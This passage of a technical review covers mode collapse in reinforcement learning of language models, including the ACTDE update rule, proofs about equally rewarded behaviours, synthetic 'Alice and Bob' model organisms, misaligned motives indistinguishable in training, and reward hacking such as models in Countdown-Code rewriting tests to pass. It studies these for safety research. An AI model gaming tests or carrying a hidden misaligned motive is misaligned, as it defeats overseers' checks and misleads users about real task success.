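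That would also help explain the early gains. In five models, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in majority votes pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled across a large batch, so the average update pointed the same way as it would with correct labels. Of 76 prompts whose majority answer was wrong, 82% were still set to improve from an update based on the wrong votes. This is consistent with Ding, whose simulations also start with no shared error on average. The collapse grows from a small random imbalance, which a measurement early in training could easily miss.

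Predictions are more precise for a simpler kind of collapse, in which the model settles on its own majority answer to each problem. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a softmax policy on a single problem with a bonus for rare answers. They calculated that, for groups of G samples, preventing collapse requires a bonus coefficient above 1/log(G−1), or about 0.37 for groups of 16, if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and two to three times as much if it is added afterwards. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 maths problems, the measured thresholds were close to both predictions. The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples and raised Pass@32, but lowered Pass@1. They also proved that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a correct minority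 answer available but cannot make it the majority.

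## An update rule against mode collapse, tried on a small transformer

Bonuses for entropy or rare answers counter mode collapse by adding to the reward. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) instead proposed changing the update rule. The post was an early attempt to draw a safety lesson from a two-armed bandit and then test it on a neural network.

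### Unlimited reinforcement from a small difference

In the paper's example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Each word starts with a probability of 50%. The model keeps a single estimate v of the expected reward, starting at 0. After each draw, it adds the advantage, the reward minus v, to the logit of the chosen word, then sets v to the reward it just received.

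If the model draws "wedding" first, the advantage is 1 and the word's probability rises to 73%. A draw of "party" then has an advantage of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which raises "wedding" to 82%. The next "wedding" has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which raises it to 88%. Every switch between the words widens the gap between their logits by 0.5, and nothing ever stops this. (It does slow down, because a switch requires drawing the rarer word. A gap of 10 takes about 13,000 draws on average.)

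Turner regards reward as shaping the computations inside a network, not as specifying which output is best. On that view, one kind of event should provide only limited reinforcement, so that a badly chosen reward does limited damage. The post also describes how the update can keep the model from trying better options. If "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" earned a reward of 2, the model might never produce that sentence and receive the reward, because training would already have made "party" too rare.

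### A separate baseline for each action

A temporal-difference (TD) error is the difference between what a learner receives and what it predicted. Turner and Einhorn's action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE, takes the prediction for the chosen action instead of the prediction for the situation as a whole:

$$A^*(s,a)=R+\gamma\,v(s')-q(s,a)$$

Here q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the value of action a in state s, and γv(s′) is the discounted value of the next state, which is zero in a bandit. This baseline differs between actions, unlike an ordinary one, so it changes the average update and therefore what the policy learns.

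In the example, the first "wedding" has an error of 1, which raises q for that word to 1. Every later "wedding" has an error of zero. Likewise, the first "party" raises its q to 0.5, and later ones leave it unchanged. The logits stop at 1 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 62% and 38%.

The general result follows from comparing the two updates. An error of δ raises the action's logit by δ and its value estimate by αδ, where α is the learning rate for values. The total change in the logit is therefore always the total change in q divided by α. If q starts at zero and ends at the true reward, the policy settles at

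$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\alpha}$$

where π₀ is the initial policy. The post sets α to 1. From equal probabilities, rewards of 10 and 11 then give 27% and 73%, whereas PPO would push the second option towards 100%. With α = 0.1, however, even the rewards of 0.5 and 1 lead to 0.7% and 99.3%, so the protection depends on the scale of the rewards and on a learning rate.

One commenter asked whether the rule just predicts each reward and converts the predictions into probabilities. Turner agreed that it does for a tabular policy that starts uniform. A learner whose value estimates are already correct therefore never changes its policy.

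Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) restates the known result that the best policy under this objective is proportional to π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β). ACTDE settles on exactly this policy when β equals α. Turner and Einhorn hoped their rule might make KL penalties less necessary, and in the tabular case it does so by reproducing their effect.

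The formula also relies on a simplified update that adds the whole error to the chosen logit and leaves the others unchanged. With the same errors, the REINFORCE update puts "wedding" at 57% if the model draws it first and at 68% if it draws "party" first. The policy still does not collapse, but its final probabilities now depend on chance.

The post's most safety-relevant example concerns wireheading, in which an agent obtains reward by taking control of the reward signal. Eating pizza earns 10, wireheading earns 100, and the policy starts with a 1% probability of choosing pizza. According to the post, ACTDE ends with a probability of 0.02%, but the formula gives about 8 × 10⁻⁴², because a reward gap of 90 multiplies the odds of pizza by e⁻⁹⁰. From the same starting point, a final probability of 0.02% would correspond to a reward gap of only about 3.9. The logits do stay finite, as the post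 argues, but the policy would practically never choose pizza.

### A prisoner's dilemma against its own past

Einhorn tested the rule on a transformer with three layers, an embedding dimension of 12 and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model took the history of moves as input and played each round against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
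|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 2 |
| Defect | −1.76 | −0.74 |

Defecting pays more at once but makes the next round worse. With each later reward counting half as much as the one before it, the best strategy is to alternate. (Without discounting, steady cooperation would win easily, with 0.5 per round against an average of 0.12.)

With PPO, the model learned the alternating strategy almost immediately and played it with a probability close to 1. With ACTDE, the model also alternated at first but then moved back towards a mixture. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of alternating rose above 0.9, then declined to about 0.7 after 10,000 epochs. Individual runs differed considerably, and the results were sensitive to details such as the loss function for the value estimates and whether the advantages were rescaled.

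Turner and Einhorn could not tell where the policy would end up. If it followed the tabular formula, using each strategy's return averaged over both opening moves, it would end with about 42% on alternating and 29% each on constant cooperation and constant defection. A uniform policy would have 33% on each. These end points are close together, and the average run was still far from both. After a trial with different payoffs, they leaned towards thinking the policy was heading for uniform. That would be a serious defect, because a uniform policy has learned nothing from the rewards.

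There is no reason to expect a network to reach the tabular end point, because the proof requires every error to move a logit and its value estimate in a fixed proportion, and shared weights break that link. The experiment also provides little evidence about mode collapse in the usual sense. Alternating was the single best strategy, so PPO worked as its designers intended, and the game had no set of equally good outputs whose variety the new rule could have preserved. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the pretrained language models did not learn to play.

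### What the commenters disputed

In *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, Sourbut argued that the post was wrong to blame mode collapse on swings in the estimate v. The estimate swings because its learning rate is constant, which is a standard textbook problem. He attributed the collapse to exploration instead, since a policy that updates greedily on what it has already seen may never try the alternatives enough. Turner replied that the swings did cause collapse in his example, and that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate.

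The arithmetic supports Sourbut on the swings. If v always equals the policy's true average reward, the gap between "wedding" and "party" still grows at an average rate of p(1−p) per draw, where p is the probability of "wedding", and this rate is never zero. But better exploration would not prevent the collapse either, since exact gradients, which need no exploration, also end with all the probability on the better arm. Poor exploration can explain why a policy settles on the wrong arm, but the policy concentrates on "wedding" because it is trained to maximise expected reward, which any probability left on "party" lowers.

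Other objections concerned whether concentration is bad at all. Sourbut wrote that once people know with confidence which option is best, a policy should choose it nearly always, and gave the example of choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face. Turner answered that training an AI to reason correctly does not require reinforcing a line of reasoning without limit. Another commenter proposed rewards of +10 for saving a life and −10 for murder, a case where everyone wants total collapse. Starting from equal odds, a policy trained using ACTDE with α = 1 would choose murder with a probability of about two in a billion. The risk is larger in the same commenter's more practical example, which gives a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for possibly injuring a coworker. The dangerous action keeps a probability of about 1 in 24,000, so a warehouse robot facing that choice 1,000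 times a day would take it about once every 24 days.

Turner also came to doubt that the theory explained the language models that had prompted it. According to a footnote to the post, he originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for their mode collapse, but later evidence made him think it was less responsible. The best-known example was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a researcher at the company Conjecture found that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not share the preference for 97.

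That comparison measured next-token entropy on a handful of prompts, which can miss similarity between whole outputs. A commenter on the Conjecture post noted that a model may vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story at a wedding party. The commenter had also found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than its predecessor's.

### Is the objective to blame?

More recent work examines whether expected reward itself produces collapse. Dymetman considers a grader that gives 1 to correct outputs and 0 to the rest. Every policy that is always correct has an expected reward of 1, whether it repeats one answer or varies among thousands. A small KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of variety. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to its correct outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

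This reassurance holds only if the rewards are exactly equal and the policy can represent that target. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.01, the odds of the first output over the second grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise traces mode collapse to the target specified by common penalty settings.

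Dymetman tested the second condition on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, with a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token could depend only on the middle one, so it could not represent the ideal target. Exact gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, but on 000 alone when β was 0.1. According to Dymetman, this happens because correctness outweighs everything else in the objective when β is small.

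But the last step happened because gradient ascent failed to reach a better policy, not because of the objective. A policy that always copies the previous token is always correct, and it can spread its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the same proportions as the original model. It is therefore closer to the original model than a policy that only produces 000, so it scores higher for every positive β. Dymetman saw a similar failure with a policy that could represent the target, and starting from a solution found with a larger β reduced the failure substantially.

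Sinha, Elango and Liu blame the objective more firmly in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They consider a softmax bandit whose arms are final outcomes. The exact gradient multiplies each arm's advantage by its probability, so an outcome that is already common gains probability faster than an equally good rare one. They call this collapse inevitable and independent of the optimisation algorithm.

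But the algorithm matters, because exact natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward without the probability factor, so two equally rewarded outcomes keep their initial ratio. Entropy and KL terms also change the optimum, so they can do more than delay collapse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) concludes more carefully that binary rewards do not favour concentration and that the optimisation dynamics produce it. Collapse may not show in the reward curve, since *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a softmax bandit that coverage can collapse while expected reward rises at every step.

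Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the bandit, the logits then stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Rewards of 10 and 11 give 48% and 52%, and the wireheading example gives 9% and 91%. An outcome with zero reward disappears, which answers the objection about murder if harmful outcomes earn exactly zero. Small rewards for poor outcomes are riskier, because a thousand outcomes worth 0.01 each would together be ten times as likely as a single outcome worth 1.

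In practice, their method, IPS-GRPO, estimates each probability from how often the outcome appears in a group of responses. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model has to find as many valid solutions as possible. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions that each trained model recovered. FlowRL is an earlier method for matching a policy's distribution to the rewards.

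| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

All three methods included a KL penalty, but at the strength used it did not give GRPO wide coverage. The 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability floor, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% without a clear pattern. Even the worst was slightly better than GRPO. The method also requires a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but much harder for essays.

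The effects of the objective and the dynamics are easier to tell apart in a small transformer. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. With policy gradient, the model's paths kept losing variety after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. By then all its paths earned the same reward, but each update still trained the model on the correct paths it had just sampled. Q-learning, which trains each logit to predict the value of a step, preserved variety at convergence, although it needed rewards for intermediate steps to learn the right values. Tabular ACTDE also ties each logit to a value estimate, so this result supports Turner and Einhorn's idea better than their own experiment did.

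## Why the initially likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours wins

Sinha and colleagues remark that a common outcome gains probability faster than an equally good rare one, which leads to a theorem. Suppose a tabular softmax policy follows the exact gradient in continuous time, two arms share the highest reward, and at least one other arm has a lower reward. If one of the two best arms starts out more likely, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing. Geodesic credits Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) with the first proof and gives a shorter one. The two works share an author. Barzdukas and colleagues also trained language models to test whether reinforcement learning selects among behaviours as the theory predicts.

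### The proof

Call the two best arms 1 and 2, with arm 1 the likelier. Let r\* be their reward and J the policy's mean reward. The exact gradient moves each logit at a speed equal to the arm's probability times its advantage, and the log of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the gap between their logits. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(2)}=\dot\theta_1-\dot\theta_2=\big(\pi(1)-\pi(2)\big)\,\big(r^*-J\big)$$

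The second bracket is always positive because a softmax policy always gives the worse arm some probability, which keeps J below r\*. The first bracket is positive at the start and could turn negative only if the log ratio first fell to zero. But the log ratio rises as long as the first bracket is positive, so the ratio grows forever.

The worse arm is essential. If every arm paid the same, J would equal r\* and nothing would move.

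Barzdukas and colleagues took a longer route that gives an exact expression for the ratio. They tracked $v_a=e^{-\theta_a}$, which shrinks as an arm's logit rises. Under the exact gradient,

$$\dot v_a=-\frac{r(a)-J}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both best arms, so the difference c = v₂ − v₁ stays constant. The ratio of their probabilities is v₂/v₁ = 1 + c/v₁, which grows as v₁ shrinks.

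They left open whether the ratio grows without limit or levels off. It grows without limit. The logit speeds of all the arms sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the logits of the worse arms fall without bound, so the logits of the best arms must together rise without bound. Arm 2's logit can't rise without bound because v₂ never drops below c, so arm 1's logit must. Arm 1's probability therefore approaches 1, however small its initial lead.

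However, the initially likelier behaviour takes over slowly. The table shows a policy that chooses among three arms with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and initially succeeds 10% of the time.

| Training time | Mean reward | Probability of arm 1 | Probability of arm 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0.735 | 0.165 | 4.4 |
| 69 | 0.99 | 0.915 | 0.075 | 12 |
| 540 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.027 | 36 |

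Most of the shift in probability towards the initially likelier behaviour happens after the reward has nearly stopped rising. In this example, the ratio of the two behaviours' probabilities eventually grows with the square root of training time, so tripling the ratio takes about nine times as much training.

Earlier researchers studying convergence had little reason to examine how tied arms divide the probability, since the division does not affect expected reward. When several arms tie for best, the proofs in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* add up their probabilities. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) restricts its convergence rate to problems with a single optimal policy, partly because training can commit the policy to one optimal action at the expense of another.

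### Ties broken by chance

If the two best arms start with exactly equal probabilities, the exact gradient keeps them equal. This balance is unstable, and sampling upsets it almost at once. Suppose each of the two behaviours has a probability of 5% and the learner draws groups of eight responses. About 57% of groups contain at least one success, and in 87% of those, one behaviour appears more often than the other. The update then favours that behaviour, which makes it more likely to lead in the next group.

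This is why Geodesic's simulated runs ended with such different policies, although they all started from the same balanced one. Sampling noise opens a gap between the logits, and the feedback then widens it. For a fixed amount of training (updates times step size), the variance that sampling adds to this gap is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so small batches and large steps made the runs differ more.

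Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, had already published a similar result for sampled GRPO updates. With K responses per prompt, a learning rate η and an advantage A⁺ for each correct response, they give the expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers as

$$\eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(1)-\pi(2)\big)$$

In their simulation with three correct answers, a policy that started with equal probabilities collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three answers. They describe the loss of an answer as irreversible once its probability is far below 1/K. An answer with a probability of 0.001 is indeed rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. But Mei and colleagues proved that plain REINFORCE on a bandit keeps playing every arm, so "irreversible" seems right only for runs of limited length.

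By contrast, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that exact GRPO updates preserve the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, and that only sampling noise makes the policy drift towards one of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *G2RPO*, also treat GRPO as a flow on the set of probability distributions, but find that it steadily pushes the policy towards a single correct mode.

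Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's result differs from the theorem because they measure distance between policies differently. Their measure amounts to using natural policy gradient, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded arms fixed. A neural network doesn't exactly follow either this rule or the one in the theorem.

Counting how often each behaviour wins across repeated training runs could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose one behaviour produces 60% of the successful attempts at the start. If noise alone determines the winner, that behaviour should win about 60% of runs. If the theorem's feedback operates and batches are large, it should win nearly all of them. The distribution of outcomes over repeated language-model runs is one of the things Geodesic would like others to measure.

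### From actions to motives

The equally rewarded arms can also be internal states. Geodesic gives the example of a model that completes coding tasks equally well while "happy" or "distressed". Both states earn the same reward, so training could amplify whichever was more common at the start.

Geodesic's more worrying example concerns why a model does what it does. In its model, training adjusts the weights of several fixed "cognitive patterns", such as a wish to help the user or a wish for high reward. If pattern k has weight $w_k$ and produces action a with probability P(a | k), then

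$$\pi(a)=\sum_k w_k\,P(a\mid k),\qquad J=\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k,\qquad \rho_k=\sum_a P(a\mid k)\,r(a)$$

With softmax weights, this is a bandit whose arms are motives. Two motives that lead to the same actions in training have the same average reward ρ, so the theorem applies to them even if they lead to different actions outside training.

Geodesic simulated three patterns of behaviour: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one that usually succeeds, and a misaligned one that behaves like the aligned one in training but not outside it. The runs started with different splits of weight between the aligned and misaligned patterns. Their training curves looked the same, but only the run that started with more weight on the aligned pattern than on the misaligned one did well outside the training tasks.

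The earlier table gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let arm 1 be the aligned motive, arm 2 a misaligned one that always fails outside training, and arm 3 the ineffective one. When the training reward reaches 0.99, the model succeeds about 91% of the time outside training. If the misaligned motive instead starts at 6% and the aligned one at 4%, the training curve is identical, but the success rate outside training is 7.5%. (A lopsided start does learn a little faster than an even one. So the curve contains some information about how unequal the motives are, but none about which is ahead.)

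This result depends on the two rewards being exactly equal. If arm 2 earns slightly more reward than arm 1, v₂ − v₁ shrinks at a rate of (r(2) − r(1))/Z instead of staying constant, and in a table arm 2 eventually overtakes arm 1, though this may take a very long time. Geodesic suggests that this could help safety. A scheming motive might occasionally cause defection during training and lose reward, in which case an honest motive could gain on it from a much smaller initial weight. The same mechanism can help a bad behaviour, as in Geodesic's simulation of an exploit that earns more reward than honest work, which the next section discusses.

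The model also assumes that motives are fixed and that training only changes their weights. In a real network, an update could change what a motive leads to, or create a new one. Agents can pursue unintended goals outside their training environments. Brown and Young (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, and a later section covers it.

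### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that resemble such a mixture. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset. Each prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were otherwise the same.

They then fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts that mixed two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the reverse. Every response starts by naming the character, for example "I am Alice". Afterwards, the model sometimes answered as Alice and sometimes as Bob, and got about 40% of questions right under either label.

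The model then went through 500 steps of GRPO on only the questions labelled A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on B instead gave the same result with the labels swapped. Since the questions are identical, the model trained on A is very unlikely to have lost the knowledge it needs for B. It had learned to answer as Alice under both labels, and Alice refuses questions labelled B.

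The same thing happened with three other models, again over five runs each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Trained label: before | After | Other label: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0 | 63.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 | 79.1 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 | 91.8 | 44.3 | 0.0 |

The exact zeros partly reflect how Barzdukas and colleagues evaluated the model. During reinforcement learning, they sampled responses from the model's actual probabilities (temperature 1), but for evaluation they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A zero therefore means that greedy decoding never produced Bob on a B question, though Bob could still have had some probability. Greedy decoding can also make a gradual shift look abrupt, because a character whose probability falls from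 55% to 45% on every prompt goes from always appearing to never appearing.

Refusing is an easy way to fail, so in one variation the wrong character instead gave the letter after the correct answer. Accuracy on the untrained label then fell from 0.40 to 0.15. It did not reach zero because the small model sometimes shifts from the wrong letter and lands on the correct one by accident.

Another version dropped the labels and used two kinds of question, science and reading comprehension. When Gemma 3 4B was trained on reading comprehension, it improved from 17.2% to 34.3% on those questions and fell from 36.5% to zero on science.

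In the version closest to Geodesic's motives, which used no names, a Gemma 4 model learned to reason in English or in Chinese. It answered A questions and refused B questions when reasoning in English, and did the opposite in Chinese. Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct final answers to B questions, whatever language the model reasoned in. Chinese reasoning led to those rewarded answers. Over three runs, the share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

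They also built a model with 20 characters, each of which answers questions under three of six labels and refuses the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answers under all three. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three.

### Better against worse, or equal against equal

In the Alice and Bob experiments, the winning character earned more reward than any other. On A questions, Alice is often right and Bob always refuses. The results confirm that reinforcement learning can select the better-rewarded of several behaviours inside a network, and that the selected behaviour carries over to prompts where it does harm. They don't test whether the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours wins, and the simplest bandit, with one good arm and one bad one, predicts the same outcome.

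One of the paper's experiments contains a tie in reward, although Barzdukas and colleagues designed it to imitate a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks. Each prompt included a year, and three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning transcripts, respectively. In training on questions labelled 2025, the first character earns no reward because it refuses them, but the other two both answer and should earn about the same.

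After this training, the 2025 character appeared in 81% of responses. If the first character had disappeared and the ratio between the other two had stayed at three to one, the figure would have been 75%. The difference is in the direction the theorem predicts, but it is small enough to be only weak evidence. The exact tabular calculation gives about 96% by the time the success rate reaches 99%. Some of the remaining 19% may have been the 2024 character, in which case the ratio grew more than it seems.

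The 2026 character came back, rising to 96% when Barzdukas and colleagues next trained on 2026 questions, where only that character earns a reward. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their experiments as small and synthetic, with explicit labels and models that mostly state which character they are using. They relaxed these features one at a time but found it difficult to relax them together. Some cues remain even without the labels, since a model can tell science from reading comprehension. They were motivated by the concern that a deceptive model could behave well on training tasks and badly elsewhere, but they do not claim that their own models work like a deceptive one internally. Geodesic likewise calls them synthetic model organisms and says that its own simulations do not prove that language models will show these effects.

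### Less artificial models

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) ran a more natural test in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained models from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in several formats, some as code and some in plain language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school arithmetic. The models quickly settled on one format, usually the one that was most accurate after pretraining.

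The format that was more common at first did not always win. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 code format and 28% in the TinyGSM code format, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar shares and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model ended up using OpenMathInstruct1 and its accuracy dropped. In a tabular policy trained with exact gradients, the starting probabilities and rewards determine the outcome. Since similar initial shares led to different final formats here, chance or something inside the network seems to have mattered too.

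These formats differed in accuracy, so they were not tied. The choice between single and double quotation marks is a better candidate for a tie, because it should not affect whether a program is correct. Zhao and colleagues tracked this choice in a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, whose programs began with a comment in either style. During training, the model settled on one style, but a single case is not enough to show that the initially more common style tends to win.

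In a network, the same behaviour also need not win on every problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning led to the use of different strategies, all found in the pretraining data, for different types of problem. The theorem allows this if each type of problem is a separate context. In the Alice and Bob models, by contrast, the choice of character carried over from one label to the other, which we would not expect from a table.

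Lochab and colleagues tested a remedy on language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their method keeps the total credit for correct responses fixed but gives more of it to responses to which the model assigns low probability. On Qwen2.5-7B, average Pass@64 over five maths benchmarks was 73.2%, compared with 68.4% for GRPO, and Pass@1 was almost unchanged (33.9% compared with 34.1%). On the smallest model, Pass@64 rose by 3.5 points but Pass@1 fell by 2. The gains are indirect evidence that GRPO reinforces rare correct answers too little, because the theory concerns strategies, while the method weights each response by the probability of its exact wording.

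Geodesic proposes a more direct experiment. Before reinforcement learning, researchers would fine-tune a model to show some trait that does not affect the reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", and vary how often the trait appears. If the theorem applies to neural networks, a trait that starts in most of the successful responses should spread, and one that starts in a minority should fade.

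## Reward hacking and reasoning about reward in small models

When two behaviours earn different rewards, the one with the higher reward eventually takes over, though a small starting share can delay this for a long time. Geodesic uses this to model reward hacking with three arms: failing, doing the task honestly, and using an exploit that satisfies the grader without doing the task. Failing earns 0. The model can solve only 80% of the tasks, so honest work earns 0.8 on average, while the exploit always works and earns 1.

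### An exploit that starts behind

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.90 for failure, 0.09 for honest work and 0.01 for the exploit. The mean reward is 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.082, which makes the advantages −0.082, 0.718 and 0.918. Multiplying each advantage by its action's probability gives logit speeds of −0.074, 0.065 and 0.009. The exploit has the largest advantage, but honest work's logit rises seven times as fast because the policy tries honest work nine times as often.

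Solving the equations numerically, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, gives the following course.

| Training time | Honest work | Exploit | Mean reward | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 22 | 93% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 74% |
| 470 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 1,500 | 99% | 1.0% | 0.80 | 79% |
| 1,805 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 40% |
| 1,840 | 10% | 90% | 0.98 | 8% |

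As in the self-trapping example, the logit of honest work rises only while failures keep the mean reward below 0.8. Failures become rare, and once the exploit is more than four times as likely as failure, the mean passes 0.8 and the logit of honest work starts to fall. The exploit's reward is still 0.2 above the mean at that point, so its logit keeps rising. After a plateau of well over a thousand units of time, the exploit's probability goes from 10% to 90% in under 70. Someone who stopped training on the plateau would have an honest model and see no sign of the coming switch in the reward curve.

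The length of the plateau depends heavily on the starting values. If the exploit starts at 0.1% and honest work at 9.9%, the two become equal only after about 286,000 units, nearly 160 times as long. So in this model, keeping exploits out of the data used before reinforcement learning greatly delays the exploit but does not prevent it permanently.

With few samples, chance can undo that protection. In one run out of ten, the first attempt that doesn't fail will be the exploit. If the learning rate is large enough for a single lucky group to raise the exploit's logit by 1, the odds of honest work over the exploit fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and another exploit is more likely to follow soon. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, some starting points ended at the exploit in some runs, even though they stayed honest under the exact gradient for the same amount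 of training.

The average of 0.8 also combines two kinds of task. On tasks the model can solve, honest work and the exploit both earn 1, and whichever was more likely at the start becomes more likely still. On the fifth of tasks it cannot solve, only the exploit earns anything. A table with a separate entry for each task would therefore learn to cheat on the unsolvable tasks and stay honest on the others. In a network, tasks share weights, so learning to cheat on the unsolvable tasks can also make the model cheat on the solvable ones.

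### Cheating in Countdown-Code

Language models offer fairly direct evidence here. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers into a target value. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file with the test that checks it. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, so a model can earn it by rewriting the test. A second, hidden check records whether the answer is right.

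Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the experiment with the rest, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. All the fine-tuned models still started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 80–90% during training. In some models, correct solutions became rarer as cheating spread, so cheating replaced solutions the models had been able to find.

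To separate the effect of the share of cheats from that of the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. In all three small models, cheating started earlier when the share was higher. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate ended at around 80% for all three shares. This matches the bandit's prediction that the rewards determine the final rate of cheating, while the starting share determines how long cheating takes to emerge.

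The two Qwen models in that experiment fit the bandit less well. With 5% cheats, their cheating rates levelled off at about 19% and 40%, and with more cheats, at 45–52%. A single three-armed bandit would not level off at these rates, because its cheating rate changes fastest at intermediate values. A mixture of solvable and unsolvable puzzles would explain the plateaus if the models cheated mainly on the puzzles they could not solve. Llama-3.1-8B never cheated much, even after fine-tuning on the cheats. The bandit can account for this only by assuming that the run was too short, but the same assumption could be made about any model that doesn't cheat.

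What the models saw beforehand may also decide how they cheat. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. (The two differ in size as well as in training, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that cheating rates rose with task difficulty in most of the five models it covers. This fits the bandit's incentives, because honest work earns less on harder tasks. But the bandit is about how models learn, and this result describes how they behave once trained.

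### Which errors in a reward do harm

In Geodesic's example, honest work earns a decent reward and is tried more often than the exploit, which earns the most, so it delays learning of the exploit. That delay is welcome, but a similar delay is a problem when the highest-reward output is also the one the designers want. An error in the reward can then help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for policy gradient. It distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward used in training, and classifies errors in the proxy by their effect on the growth of the true reward.

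| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output earns more than the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output that starts out likelier than the best one earns a middling reward | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
| An output earns a wrong reward below the policy's initial average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the initial policy hardly ever produces earns a wrong reward | Benign for a limited time |
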